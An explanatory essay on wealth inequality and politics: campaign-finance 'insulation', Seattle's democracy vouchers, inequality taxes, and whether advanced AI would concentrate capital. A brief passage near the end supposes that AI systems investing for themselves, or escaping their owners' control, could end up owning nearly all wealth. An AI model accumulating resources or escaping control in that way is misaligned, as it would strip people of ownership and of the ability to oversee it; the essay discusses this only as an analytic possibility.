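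Rawls also gives this demand priority over the difference principle, which could make insulation very valuable. In the earlier table of four sets of rules, the difference principle selected heavier taxes, which left a bus driver with $60,000 and a rich household with $1.5 million. Suppose incomes of $1.5 million always buy political influence but incomes of $200,000 don't. Rawls would then seem to favour very heavy taxes, which would cost the bus driver $5,000 a year, though scholars dispute whether he accepted this. If campaign laws could protect politics equally well, she could keep the $5,000.

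### Four routes from money to influence

In *Money in Politics* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Christiano distinguishes four ways money influences politics. It affects lawmaking, which proposals come up, the opinions people form, and the economic limits on what a government can do.

In the simplest case, a donor pays for a campaign and gets a policy in return. Bribery laws, caps on donations and bans on corporate donations can block this exchange. It may also be fairly rare. According to La Vie des idées' *Money Is the Gatekeeper of Politics*, research suggests that few politicians change their votes for money, and that donors more often support politicians who already champion their interests.

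Money can therefore limit who runs for office even if no one strikes a bargain. If a serious campaign costs $1 million and only rich people donate, candidates whom the rich dislike will struggle to run, and voters will choose among those who remain. Governments can respond by limiting campaign spending and funding campaigns with public money.

In the United States, the courts make this difficult. The American Interest's *Courting Corruption* (2017) describes how the Supreme Court, in *Citizens United*, narrowed political corruption to something like bribery. The Court concluded that independent spending, which is spending by outsiders that bypasses the candidate's campaign, does not corrupt. It relied partly on an earlier case whose record of more than 100,000 pages contained no direct example of a vote exchanged for spending. This is evidence that outright deals are rare, but it is little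 help in judging gatekeeping, which works without deals.

Rich people also shape public opinion by paying for advertising, think tanks, newspapers, research and charitable foundations. A government can restrict political advertising, guarantee every candidate airtime, and regulate control of the media. The economist Julia Cagé proposes that newspapers become nonprofit companies whose investors can never withdraw their capital. Anyone who supplied more than 10% of the capital would get votes for only a third of their investment, and smaller contributors, such as journalists and readers, would get extra votes.

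Finally, money is a source of power in its own right. If a government imposes a costly environmental rule, companies can cut their investment, unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. The political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote in 1977 that "government leadership must often defer to business leadership" (quoted in Kenworthy, *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*). Bennett and colleagues point out that nobody has to intend this. Even if a company moves a factory only because the rule made it unprofitable, the next government will take note.

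Election laws can't block this route. A country could restrict the movement of money across its borders, agree on common tax rates with its neighbours, or invest public money when private investors leave. All of these are costly, and public investment changes who owns the country's capital, so it doesn't count as insulation.

The threat to leave is sometimes empty. An economic researcher interviewed by the Stone Center (2025) points to Massachusetts, where a special tax on millionaires' incomes raised nearly $3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, far more than expected. The researcher says that millionaires are not leaving. This evidence comes from only one state, and a family with children in school may be less willing to move than a company deciding where to build its next factory.

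### Could better rules be enough?

In *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, Lovett thinks that banning donations and restricting lobbying would largely keep money out of politics. In his view, such policies explain why money buys much less influence in Sweden than in the United States, and American writers sometimes mistake a problem that is intractable in their country for one that is intractable everywhere.

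Lovett gives no figures for Sweden. His claim is also in tension with Elkjær and Klitgaard's finding that bias towards the rich is weaker in the United States than elsewhere, although that is little evidence about billionaires.

The philosopher Jeppe von Platz is more cautious. He says that whether a country can insulate its politics is an empirical question, and that anyone who thinks it impossible has to show that "no feasible insulation scheme would work". This is a demanding standard, because critics would have to rule out schemes that nobody has tried. The standard is fair for someone who says that insulation can never work, but someone who defends large fortunes on the ground that insulation makes them harmless also has to show that some scheme does work.

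Cagé's plan, which Alì describes in *Enlarging Political Imagination*, is among the most ambitious. It would cap each person's donations to parties and candidates at €200 a year, ban company donations and strictly limit campaign spending. Each voter would get a publicly funded voucher, worth €7 in France, to give to a political movement. The plan would also reserve a third to a half of the seats in parliament for lists that reflect the population's occupations. In France, at least half of the people on these lists might be manual workers, employees and people in insecure jobs. Cagé also criticises the tax relief that donors get in countries such as France and Germany. Since the rich give most, poorer taxpayers help to pay for the political preferences of the rich.

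In the imaginary country, the plan needs both a cap and vouchers. If every household gave 1% of its income, the richest 1% would supply half of the money. With a $200 cap, everyone would give $200 and the rich would supply 1% of the total. But most ordinary households don't donate. If only the rich donated, the cap would cut their donations from $500 million to $2 million, but they would still supply all of the money. If every household also received and used a $7 voucher, everyone else would add almost $7 million, and the rich would supply about 23% of the total.

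### What happened in Seattle

Seattle has tested part of this idea since 2017 through a "democracy voucher" program that voters approved in 2015. In each regular election cycle, the city sends residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office. Candidates who accept vouchers agree to limit their spending. In 2017 the city also lowered the maximum anyone could give a candidate from $700 to $500, though it has since raised the limit to $650.

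Barnett, Grow and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Election Report*, compare donations to candidates for the city council's at-large seats, which the whole city elects, before and after the change. The share of donors who gave less than $100 rose from 42% in 2015 to 65% in 2025. The average contribution fell from $203 to $103, and the share of money from outside the city fell from 27% to 11%.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that vouchers caused this, so Griffith and Noonen, in *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, compared changes in Seattle with changes in other cities in Washington and California. They estimate that the programme raised total contributions to council candidates by 62% to 100% in its first two elections. More people also ran for office, according to the University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of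 candidates in city elections* (2022).

In 2025 every winning candidate took part in the programme, according to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*. Katie Wilson raised about $1.02 million in the race for mayor, more than three-quarters of it in vouchers. She beat the incumbent, who had raised $1.16 million, by 2,011 votes. This is fairly strong evidence that public money can weaken the gatekeeper's hold on elections, but it doesn't show whether the city's decisions have moved closer to what poorer residents want.

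Few residents use their vouchers. Bolts' *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* reports that 1.7% of adults donated in 2015, while 7.6% of eligible residents used vouchers in 2021 and 4.7% in 2023. Cascade PBS explains that spending limits keep voucher use below about 10%, because candidates who reach their limit can't use more vouchers.

People who use vouchers may not differ much from those who gave before. Yorgason (2024) finds in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors* that the programme most strongly mobilised the kinds of people already overrepresented among donors. Henderson and Han found in a field experiment, reported in *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*, that outreach about vouchers mostly activated people already engaged in politics. Donors now come from more parts of the city, though. In 2025 each of the seven districts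 supplied at least 9% of donors to at-large council candidates, whereas in 2015 one supplied less than 4%.

The spending limits have been harder to maintain. In August 2025 the City of Seattle released Dionne Foster, a council candidate using vouchers, from her spending cap. Her opponent, the incumbent, had stayed out of the programme and raised about $621,000. The city can't impose the cap on candidates who don't take vouchers, or on outsiders who buy their own advertisements. Outside spending has grown quickly in mayoral races, where candidates could first use vouchers in 2021.

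| Mayoral election | Vouchers | Given to candidates | Independent spending | Independent spending per $1 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No | $2.22 million | $0.56 million | $0.25 |
| 2017 | No | $1.60 million | $0.91 million | $0.57 |
| 2021 | Yes | $4.03 million | $2.41 million | $0.60 |
| 2025 | Yes | $2.65 million | $2.38 million | $0.90 |

Vouchers are unlikely to be the main cause, because the biggest proportional jump in independent spending per dollar given came in 2017, before mayoral candidates could use them. The city lowered its limit on donations that year, so some donors may have spent money themselves that they could no longer give. But supporters of the programme say the growth follows a national trend, and four elections are too few to tell. The figures do show that outsiders can spend almost as much as candidates raise, even when donations to candidates are limited.

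### Where the rules run out

Anderson seems to rely on insulation, since she rarely calls for limits on economic inequality. Other philosophers, including Alan Thomas and Christian Schemmel, reject insulation. Thomas would instead spread the ownership of capital so widely that there would be no great fortunes to keep out of politics. Alì sorts the reasons for rejecting insulation into three kinds. Some critics doubt that any government could fully implement it. Others say that even if it worked, inequality would still be wrong for other reasons, such as humiliating differences in status. Alì makes the third kind of objection, arguing that insulation would leave the rich with too much political influence even if a government implemented it perfectly.

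The point about other reasons is right, but it matters only to people who object to more than political capture, such as those who hold a relational objection. Bennett and colleagues note that insulation, by definition, addresses the influence of wealth in the state and not power inside the economy, such as an employer's power over workers.

Alì argues that Cagé's plan would block only the first two of Christiano's routes. Limits on donations and spending would stop people from buying votes or choosing the candidates, but the rich would still influence opinion. For example, the businessman Bernard Arnault withdrew his advertising from the newspaper *Le Monde* over its reporting on the Paradise Papers, a leak about offshore wealth. A rule about shareholders' votes wouldn't have stopped him, because he was acting as an advertiser.

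Alì also considers applying Cagé's voting rules to foundations and think tanks. If small donors gained control, rich founders would move their money into another legal form, and if they didn't, the founders would stay in charge and could also collect a tax break. Small donors can only balance a billionaire if they have enough money to give, so the effect of the rules still depends on how unequal wealth is. Reserving seats for workers wouldn't help much either, because they would still debate within an agenda that the rich had shaped. Restricting who may fund research or argument would go further, but it would limit freedom of expression.

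This is a good argument that regulation can't give everyone equal influence over public opinion, but it doesn't show how much extra influence the rich would keep, since a billionaire can fund a think tank that persuades nobody. Someone who wants strict political equality should agree with Alì, while someone who only wants to prevent tax laws written for millionaires might find that Cagé's plan does enough.

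Alì is less convincing about the threat to withdraw investment. He concludes that a country must limit economic inequality, because no campaign rule can remove this threat. But a million small shareholders would also move their savings to a country where profits were higher. Concentrated ownership makes the threat easier to organise, since fewer people have to agree, but spreading ownership widely would not remove it.

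Prinz, Rossi and Westphal (2025), in *To Protect Democracy from Oligarchy We Must Fight Inequality, but also Hierarchy*, think even a low cap on wealth wouldn't be enough. In a hierarchical society, they argue, fairly small differences in wealth can become important differences in status, and people with high status spread ideas that favour them. They also discuss giving ordinary citizens their own institutions, loosely modelled on the tribunes who represented the common people of ancient Rome. One example is a randomly chosen assembly with power to review tax avoidance. They think wealth caps and such assemblies could limit the damage, but that a democracy free from oligarchy would need much less hierarchy of every kind.

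They don't estimate how far public opinion follows status. If they are right, though, redistribution is only a partial remedy, just as insulation is. Lovett suggests that a society might also insulate status from wealth if people came to see conspicuous consumption as shameful and accumulation as wasteful. A parliament can't simply enact this change, as it can a donation cap.

### Who would pass the rules?

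Insulation also faces a circular problem, because legislators who depend on rich donors would have to pass the rules that end this dependence, and later legislators would have to keep them. A scholar of oligarchy, interviewed in FORO (2025), says it is not easy to find oligarchs in any country who have used their political influence to reduce oligarchs' power.

Seattle's voters got round this problem by adopting vouchers in a ballot, and in August 2025 they renewed the programme with 59% of the vote. But a local ballot can't overturn a Supreme Court ruling, so the voters couldn't have banned independent spending.

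Redistribution faces the same obstacle, because the legislators who won't limit donations probably won't tax their donors' fortunes either. The circular problem is therefore no reason to prefer redistribution at first, but it may be a reason to prefer it later. Insulation leaves the fortunes in place, so their owners can keep paying people to find gaps in the rules. Redistribution would leave them less to spend on getting it repealed. The researcher at the Stone Center favors both limiting wealth and blocking its channels to power, since hardly anything in the United States now does either.

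### Could taxing the rich make capture worse?

Freiman doubts that redistribution is the safer choice. People need both the means and a motive to capture politics, and he argues that taxes which reduce the means increase the motive, because power over a government is worth more to people when it can take more from them. Spending $1.5 million on lobbyists to escape a $1 million tax would lose them money, but spending it to escape a $2 million tax would save them $500,000.

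Freiman compares this to a bar where customers tip the bartender in return for free drinks. An owner who wants to stop this shouldn't raise prices, because nobody would tip $7 to avoid paying for a $5 drink, but many people would to avoid paying for a $10 one. He adds that when taxes make earning money less rewarding, people will put more effort into politics instead, as shoppers buy margarine when butter becomes expensive.

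In the imaginary country, heavier taxes cut a rich household's income from $5 million to $1.5 million a year, so a complete exemption would be worth $3.5 million a year. The household would have less to spend on lobbying, but $1.5 million still pays for plenty of it.

Freiman's argument works best for tax loopholes. Many companies lobby for other favours, such as subsidies or protection from foreign competitors, and high taxes make these worth less. If a subsidy adds $1 million to an owner's income, she keeps $800,000 of it when the tax rate is 20% and $400,000 when it is 60%. Higher taxes therefore strengthen the motive to lobby for loopholes but weaken the motive to lobby for these other favours. For the same reason, people won't switch from business to politics if the government taxes their income from both.

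Freiman grants that only evidence can settle which effect is larger. Bennett and colleagues say that high taxes and relative equality in rich countries after the Second World War eased the tension between capitalism and democracy. This is some evidence against Freiman's view, though much else was different then.

His reasoning also gives some support to insulation. He points out that governments usually discourage harmful behaviour by making it more expensive, as when they tax pollution. A tax on high incomes falls on everyone who earns one, including people who have never hired a lobbyist, while a limit on donations or a ban on bribes targets attempts to buy influence.

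### Insulating opportunity

A country could try to protect opportunity in the same way. It could spend the same amount on every child's schooling, ban universities from favouring donors' children, and choose its surgeons by a fair exam. This would meet Scanlon's demand for procedural fairness, and it could give every child good enough teaching to develop a surgeon's abilities, without changing any parent's income.

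Equal schools can't make up for the advantages that rich parents buy outside them. Suppose 1% of children have rich parents, and private tutoring makes them ten times as likely as other children to win one of 100 surgical training places. The rich children would win about nine places instead of one. The government could offer free tutoring to everyone, but rich parents could then buy more, and few people would accept a law against parents helping their children.

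Equal schooling also leaves the rewards as unequal as before. If surgeons earn $5 million and bus drivers $50,000, parents have a strong reason to get around any rule that keeps the competition for top jobs fair. They would have much less reason if surgeons earned $100,000. However good the schools are, somebody still has to drive the buses. Better schools can change who does that job, but they don't by themselves make it pay more.

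### Taxing inequality like pollution

Insulation requires a government to find and block each route by which inequality does harm. Morten Støstad and Frank Cowell suggest another approach in *Inequality as an externality* (2024). An externality is an effect of someone's economic choices on people who had no part in them, such as smoke from a factory. People affect the level of inequality through the jobs they take and the money they earn. If inequality causes crime, distrust or bad government, choices that increase it harm everyone else. In an example from Støstad's *The power of treating inequality as an externality*, a period of high inequality leads to more crime, and your bike is stolen. You are worse off even if you don't care about fairness.

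Støstad (2023) explains the idea by modifying a standard model of taxation. In the standard model, the government chooses tax rules to maximize the sum of W(U(x, z)) over all people, where z is a person's income before tax and x is their income after tax. U is the person's well-being, which rises with x and falls with the effort of earning z, and W determines how much that well-being counts. If a billionaire's income doubles and nobody else's changes, the outcome in this model is better or at least no worse, because nobody else's U has changed.

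Støstad replaces U(x, z) with U(x, z, Γ(θ)), where θ is the level of inequality in after-tax incomes and Γ turns it into something people care about, such as the crime rate. If the billionaire's income doubles, θ rises and everybody's well-being may fall.

This changes how much a government should tax high incomes. A higher top rate takes more of each dollar but discourages some people from earning as much. In the standard model, the lost earnings only reduce revenue. If inequality is harmful, they also help by reducing the gap. Without the externality, Støstad and Cowell's best top rate is 63%, the rate that raises the most revenue. With their middle estimate of the harm, it is 81%.

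Suppose that earnings in the top tax bracket fall steadily as the rate rises, so that a rate of 63% raises the most revenue. Raising the rate to 81% would then cut revenue from that bracket by about 13%, and the income that top earners keep from it by about 65%. Although this looks like levelling down, since the government gives up money to make the rich poorer, the loss to the rich is not pointless if the harm is real, because other people gain safer streets or better government.

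The weak point is the estimate of how much harm inequality does. Støstad says that under the middle estimate, the average American would give up 13% of their income to have Denmark's level of inequality, but this figure comes from three methods that he calls imperfect. He also thinks it is almost impossible to show convincingly what inequality does to a whole society, because something else always changes at the same time. Laboratory experiments can show that unequal pay affects trust and cooperation in small groups, but not its effect on economic growth or social unrest. The best top tax rate could exceed 90% if inequality does more harm than the middle estimate, or be below zero if inequality is useful, for example because it encourages innovation.

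The extra tax reduces inequality itself, while the insulation strategy limits the harm inequality does. If limits on donations stop wealth from distorting politics, inequality does less harm and the case for the extra tax is weaker. If insulation were complete and inequality did no other damage, the best top rate would fall back to 63%, which the government would still charge to raise money for people with low incomes.

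## Why might advanced AI concentrate wealth further?

Most of the policies discussed so far assume that people without capital can earn a living by working. Suppose again that 99% of households in the imaginary country live on wages and that the richest 1% own the companies. If machines took over all the work and total output stayed the same, the owners would each receive about $9.95 million a year, and everyone else would depend on gifts or government payments. Not counting those payments, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.49 to 0.99.

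In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that something like this could happen to the whole world. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns than other people. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

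### Why the rich have not ended up with everything

Trammell and Patel argue that capital accumulation has limited itself because machines and workers need each other. A carpenter with two hands gains a great deal from the first hammer and almost nothing from the third. As investors build more hammers, each hammer earns less, and wages rise because workers become scarce relative to hammers. Trammell and Patel compare the investors to people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one owner can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before, and everyone who drinks the water benefits.

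The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5.

In the standard model, the elasticity decides how income divides as capital grows:

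capital's income ÷ labour's income = c × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here k is the amount of capital per worker, σ is the elasticity and c is a constant. If capital receives a third of national income, it earns half as much as labour, so the ratio starts at 0.5. Suppose capital per worker then grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share to 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%. With an elasticity of 1, the exponent is zero and the share doesn't change. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises to about 1.58 and the share to about 61%.

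The same model shows what happens to the incomes themselves, if technology and the number of workers stay the same.

| Elasticity | Capital share after tenfold growth | Total wages | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.0 times as high | 0.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 61% | 1.7 times as high | 5.4 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | Unchanged | 10 times as high |

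In the top row, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn a fifth of what they did before. Wages don't fall in any row, so where the elasticity is high, workers fall behind the owners without becoming poorer.

Piketty's forecast depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and most of the evidence suggests that it has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour rather than capital, which suggests that a shortage of labour holds production back. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between 20% and 40% for a long time, which would be a strange coincidence if capital could grow without needing workers.

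Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century. Both had unusually little capital, and capital's share of income fell, although an elasticity below 1 implies that it should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily in those years, and that the economist Matthew Rognlie found the opposite pattern after leaving out housing and accounting properly for depreciation. Their case against Piketty's history is strong. It also makes their forecast a sharper break with the past, because a force that has restrained inequality for centuries would disappear.

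### When machines no longer need hands

Robots that could build, run and repair other robots would end the shortage of workers. Each new machine would add nearly as much output as the last, and capital's share of income would climb towards 100%. Trammell and Patel expect this under full automation, when machines can produce every good or service, or a close substitute, without human labour. They allow that people might still work and even earn high wages, but those wages would be a tiny part of a much larger total income.

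If AI automated almost everything but some valued services still needed people, labour's share of income might even rise. Most other things would become cheap, and households would spend more of their money on those services. Trammell and Patel accept this, so their forecast depends on machines also taking over the last important work that needs people.

How much AI concentrates wealth also depends on who owns the capital. By one estimate, the American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth, so the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

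But people do not all hold the same mix of assets. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and it is usually the home they live in, which does not help make robots or computers. The companies that make them belong mostly to the rich. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. Holdings also vary within each group, so the Gini coefficient for stock ownership is higher than the 0.90 implied by these figures alone.

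A newer Federal Reserve survey shows slightly less concentrated share ownership. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that households between the middle and the top tenth by wealth held 17% of publicly traded shares. If the bottom half still owned about 1%, the coefficient would be at least 0.8, higher than for wealth as a whole. In the same survey, the richest tenth held nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the bottom half about 2%.

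### What would keep the gap growing

Trammell and Patel guess that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. They expect it to keep rising because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns.

Differences in saving rates widen wealth gaps much faster when returns are high. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests three-quarters of its income while the other reinvests half. At a return of 5% a year, the family that saves more is less than twice as rich as the other after 50 years. At 20% a year, it is about nine times as rich. Until now, accumulation by the rich has pushed returns down and wages up, but Trammell and Patel think it would do neither under full automation.

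The rich also have access to better investments. The largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Many fast-growing companies are private, so most people can't buy their shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel explain that much of a modern company's value lies in secret technology, which small investors can't value.

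Trammell has since sounded less worried about this. In a later interview, Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he notes that private companies make up well under a fifth of the market value of sizeable American companies. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and investing in the whole economy to keep getting easier. If he is right, differences in saving would widen the gap more than differences in returns would.

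Inheritance would matter more because work would no longer make anyone rich. Today people born poor can still make a fortune by working or founding a company, and heirs can waste what they inherit. If AI systems did what founders do now, few new fortunes would replace the old ones, and an heir who spent everything could never earn it back. Families would have good reason to put their money in trusts that keep descendants from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations could keep growing too. American law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

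The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers whom imported machinery could make more productive. Once machines don't need workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly proportional to the capital it already has. Natural resources such as oil and minerals would not make up for it, because they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own some of them, including about half of South Africa's.

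Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in the interview, thinks this outcome is possible but not certain. He points out that mobile banking is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and that cheap, freely available AI models might let poor countries skip stages of development in the same way.

### Must labour's share fall to nothing?

Albrecht accepts that capital's share may rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from there to 100%. He argues that workers' share would vanish only if capital kept growing forever. More machines wear out each year as the stock grows, and people stop adding to it when the return no longer covers both that loss and their preference for spending sooner.

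For example, suppose machines now return 12% a year and savers need 8% (5% to replace what wears out and 3% for waiting). With an elasticity of 2 and a capital share that starts at a third, people keep investing until capital per worker has quadrupled. The return has then fallen to 8% and capital's share has risen to 50%, where it stays. In this example the return can never fall below 4%. If better technology more than doubled what the same machines and workers produce, the return would always stay above 8% and capital would grow without limit. But better technology also makes old machines obsolete. If AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, savers need a return of 33% instead of 8%.

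Albrecht is right that a high elasticity alone does not take capital's share to 100%. In the standard model, wages stay where they were if machines are perfect substitutes for labour (last row of the table). Here too, labour's share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing without limit. This contradicts Albrecht's view that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however little capital there was.

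His objection is weaker against the claim that AI would concentrate wealth. A rise in capital's share from a third to 70% would shift more than a third of national income from workers to owners of capital, and the rich own most capital. Capital's share might also rise further than his example suggests. Trammell thinks that people who never feel they have enough will end up with most of the wealth because they save the most, and they would keep investing at returns too low for others. And if each generation of machines does more than the last, a capital stock of the same size can replace more and more workers.

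Albrecht also doubts Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a heavy worldwide tax on capital. If savers insist on 3% after tax and the government takes a quarter of the return, they will fund only machines that return 4% before tax. Firms then have fewer machines, and wages fall. This objection matters while machines still raise wages, but much less once few people live on wages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Dos Capital* that the government could give workers the money it collects.

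### Would people still pay for people?

Imas thinks human work could keep its value because people want other people to do it. He calls such work the relational sector. It includes ballet dancers, but also doctors who leave paperwork and phone calls to AI and whose patients will pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person. In one of his experiments, people spent real money on an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the AI print's value didn't change.

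The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a similar case in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and 200 years later about 1% did, yet people found new jobs that nobody had imagined, podcasting among them. Thompson also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency. They assume that people will still envy those who have more, even when machines meet every need, so they should also assume that people will still want human company and human art. (He doubts that it would matter who owned the robots in such a world.)

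The farming example is weaker than it looks, because the factories and offices that hired former farm workers needed people to run them. Under full automation, making new products would not require human workers. Human work would keep a large share of income only if people spent a large share of their money on it because they preferred that a human do it, and that depends on how their spending changes as other things become cheaper.

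Suppose households spend $60 on machine-made goods and $40 on human services, and the price of machine-made goods falls by 90%. If people buy five times as many, they spend $30 on them, and the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 40% to 57%. If they buy twenty times as many, they spend $120 on them, and the share that goes to human services falls to 25%.

Evidence from computing gives some support to each side. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet Patel reports that the economist Chad Jones found that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, as we would expect if Imas is right. But Patel also says that renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips costs more now than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because smarter AI models make H100s more useful.

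Trammell expects people to keep finding new things to spend money on. He imagines someone in medieval Mongolia who might expect that, if machines made everything, people would get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Patel adds that the richest people spend little of their wealth on anyone's services. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth is stock in Meta, which builds data centres. If people like him own most of the capital, their demand for more capital will outweigh everyone else's demand for human baristas.

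Imas accepts that this would follow if some people want wealth for its own sake, but thinks few do, since past tycoons ended up building libraries. Patel answers that a few are enough. Trammell adds that such people already exist, and that their fortunes would have taken over the economy if heirs and foundations had not spent them. Nobody can settle this yet, and Imas admits that economists have hardly any data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved. Thompson is right that the taste for human work will probably survive, but it would have to grow about as fast as wealth to protect labour's share.

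### Would people own the capital at all?

Mowshowitz thinks that getting from the forecast's assumptions to its conclusion is "basic math", but he objects to the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. They assume that people survive and thrive alongside machines that outperform them at everything, that people can still make sensible investment decisions, and that everyone respects property claims forever, even claims to whole galaxies. Thompson also finds it odd that the property laws of 2025 would still govern such capable machines.

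The most important unstated assumption for inequality is that people remain the owners. Mowshowitz argues that the best returns would go to AI systems that invest for themselves. If the law let these systems own property, they would end up with nearly all of it, and if it didn't, they would find it hard to trade. A reader who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay also argues that AIs would end up with nearly everything, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs would know which kinds were valuable long before human investors did. The human share would then fall to roughly zero, and the heirs of today's rich would lose out along with everyone else.

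Trammell and Patel treat AI systems as capital that people own and as advisers that work for whoever pays them. The law currently treats them this way too, and a company run entirely by AI would still belong to its shareholders. But by Trammell and Patel's own reasoning, whoever saves most ends up with most of the wealth, so an AI system that reinvested everything would eventually become richer than the thriftiest family. This could happen only if the law changed or AI systems escaped their owners' control, and we can't infer from the economics how likely either is. If it happened, a Gini coefficient that counted only people would leave out most of the inequality.

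### American workers' share in late 2026

Employee pay and benefits made up a record low 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The share can fall even when pay rises, if profits grow faster. The other 50.4% includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as income from capital.

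The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure of workers' share of income, which covers businesses outside farming. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that this share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

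Economists disagree about how much of this decline is real. Imas mentions research that finds no long-run fall under constant accounting rules. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. According to EconoTimes, Barr said the decline began in 2001, sped up after the pandemic and has been particularly steep over the past year.

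AI can't have caused most of the decline, which began two decades before chatbots became popular. Barr lists three explanations from researchers: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by a few companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. AI could in principle contribute to all three.

There is little sign so far that AI has concentrated wealth by replacing workers. Barr said in the November speech that there had been "relatively little displacement", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and pointed to evidence that AI was adding jobs. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), he cited some evidence that young people were finding it harder to enter certain occupations. Imas sees a similar but faint pattern among junior software developers, whose numbers are still growing, though more slowly. He adds that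 the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is close to its 2000 peak.

These figures don't rule out a role for AI, because a boom in profits lowers workers' share of income even if nobody loses a job. Such a boom might explain some of the past year's steep fall, but it is hard to separate AI's effect from the effects of market power or weak bargaining. A falling share also doesn't show that the elasticity of substitution has passed 1, since a few dominant companies can take more of the national income without replacing any workers.

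## If AI made everyone rich, would inequality still matter?

Ben Thompson doubts that Trammell and Patel's forecast would be bad news even if it came true. If machines can do every job, he argued in Stratechery in January 2026, everyone can have all the food, clothing and services they want. He asks why it should matter who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met". He suspects the worry stems from jealousy, because people judge what they have by comparing it with what others have.

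Suppose a hundred people each own one unit of wealth. AI raises the total to 10,000 units, and one of them, Ada, ends up with 9,900. The other ninety-nine share the remaining 100, about 1.01 each. Nobody is poorer than before, but Ada owns about 9,800 times as much as anyone else, and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.98.

### Who gets what the machines make?

Thompson reasons that because machines can make everything, everyone can have everything. The machines in the example could make 100 units for each person, but Ada owns them, and the others have only 1.01 each to spend. Mowshowitz, who isn't troubled by inequality as such, says that anyone without enough capital would starve even though prices would fall. Thompson's question therefore assumes that somebody has already shared some of the gains.

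On the sufficiency view, if one unit is enough for a good life, the ninety-nine had enough before and still do, so they have no complaint. If it isn't, they have too little in a world that could give each of them a hundred times as much.

The economists' argument about diminishing returns gives a stronger reason to share. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount, much as Stevenson and Wolfers found for income and life satisfaction. Average well-being across the hundred people is then the same as if everyone had 1.11 units. By this measure, a hundredfold increase in wealth has done about as much good as an 11% increase for everyone. Dividing 1% of Ada's fortune among the others would nearly double what each of them has.

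This reason to share disappears once everyone has all they want. If wants run out at five units, bringing everyone up to that level would take 4% of Ada's fortune, and sharing more than that would do no good. There would be no reason to share at all only if wants ran out at about one unit, which is what everyone had before AI made anyone rich.

### Would Ada's life be any better?

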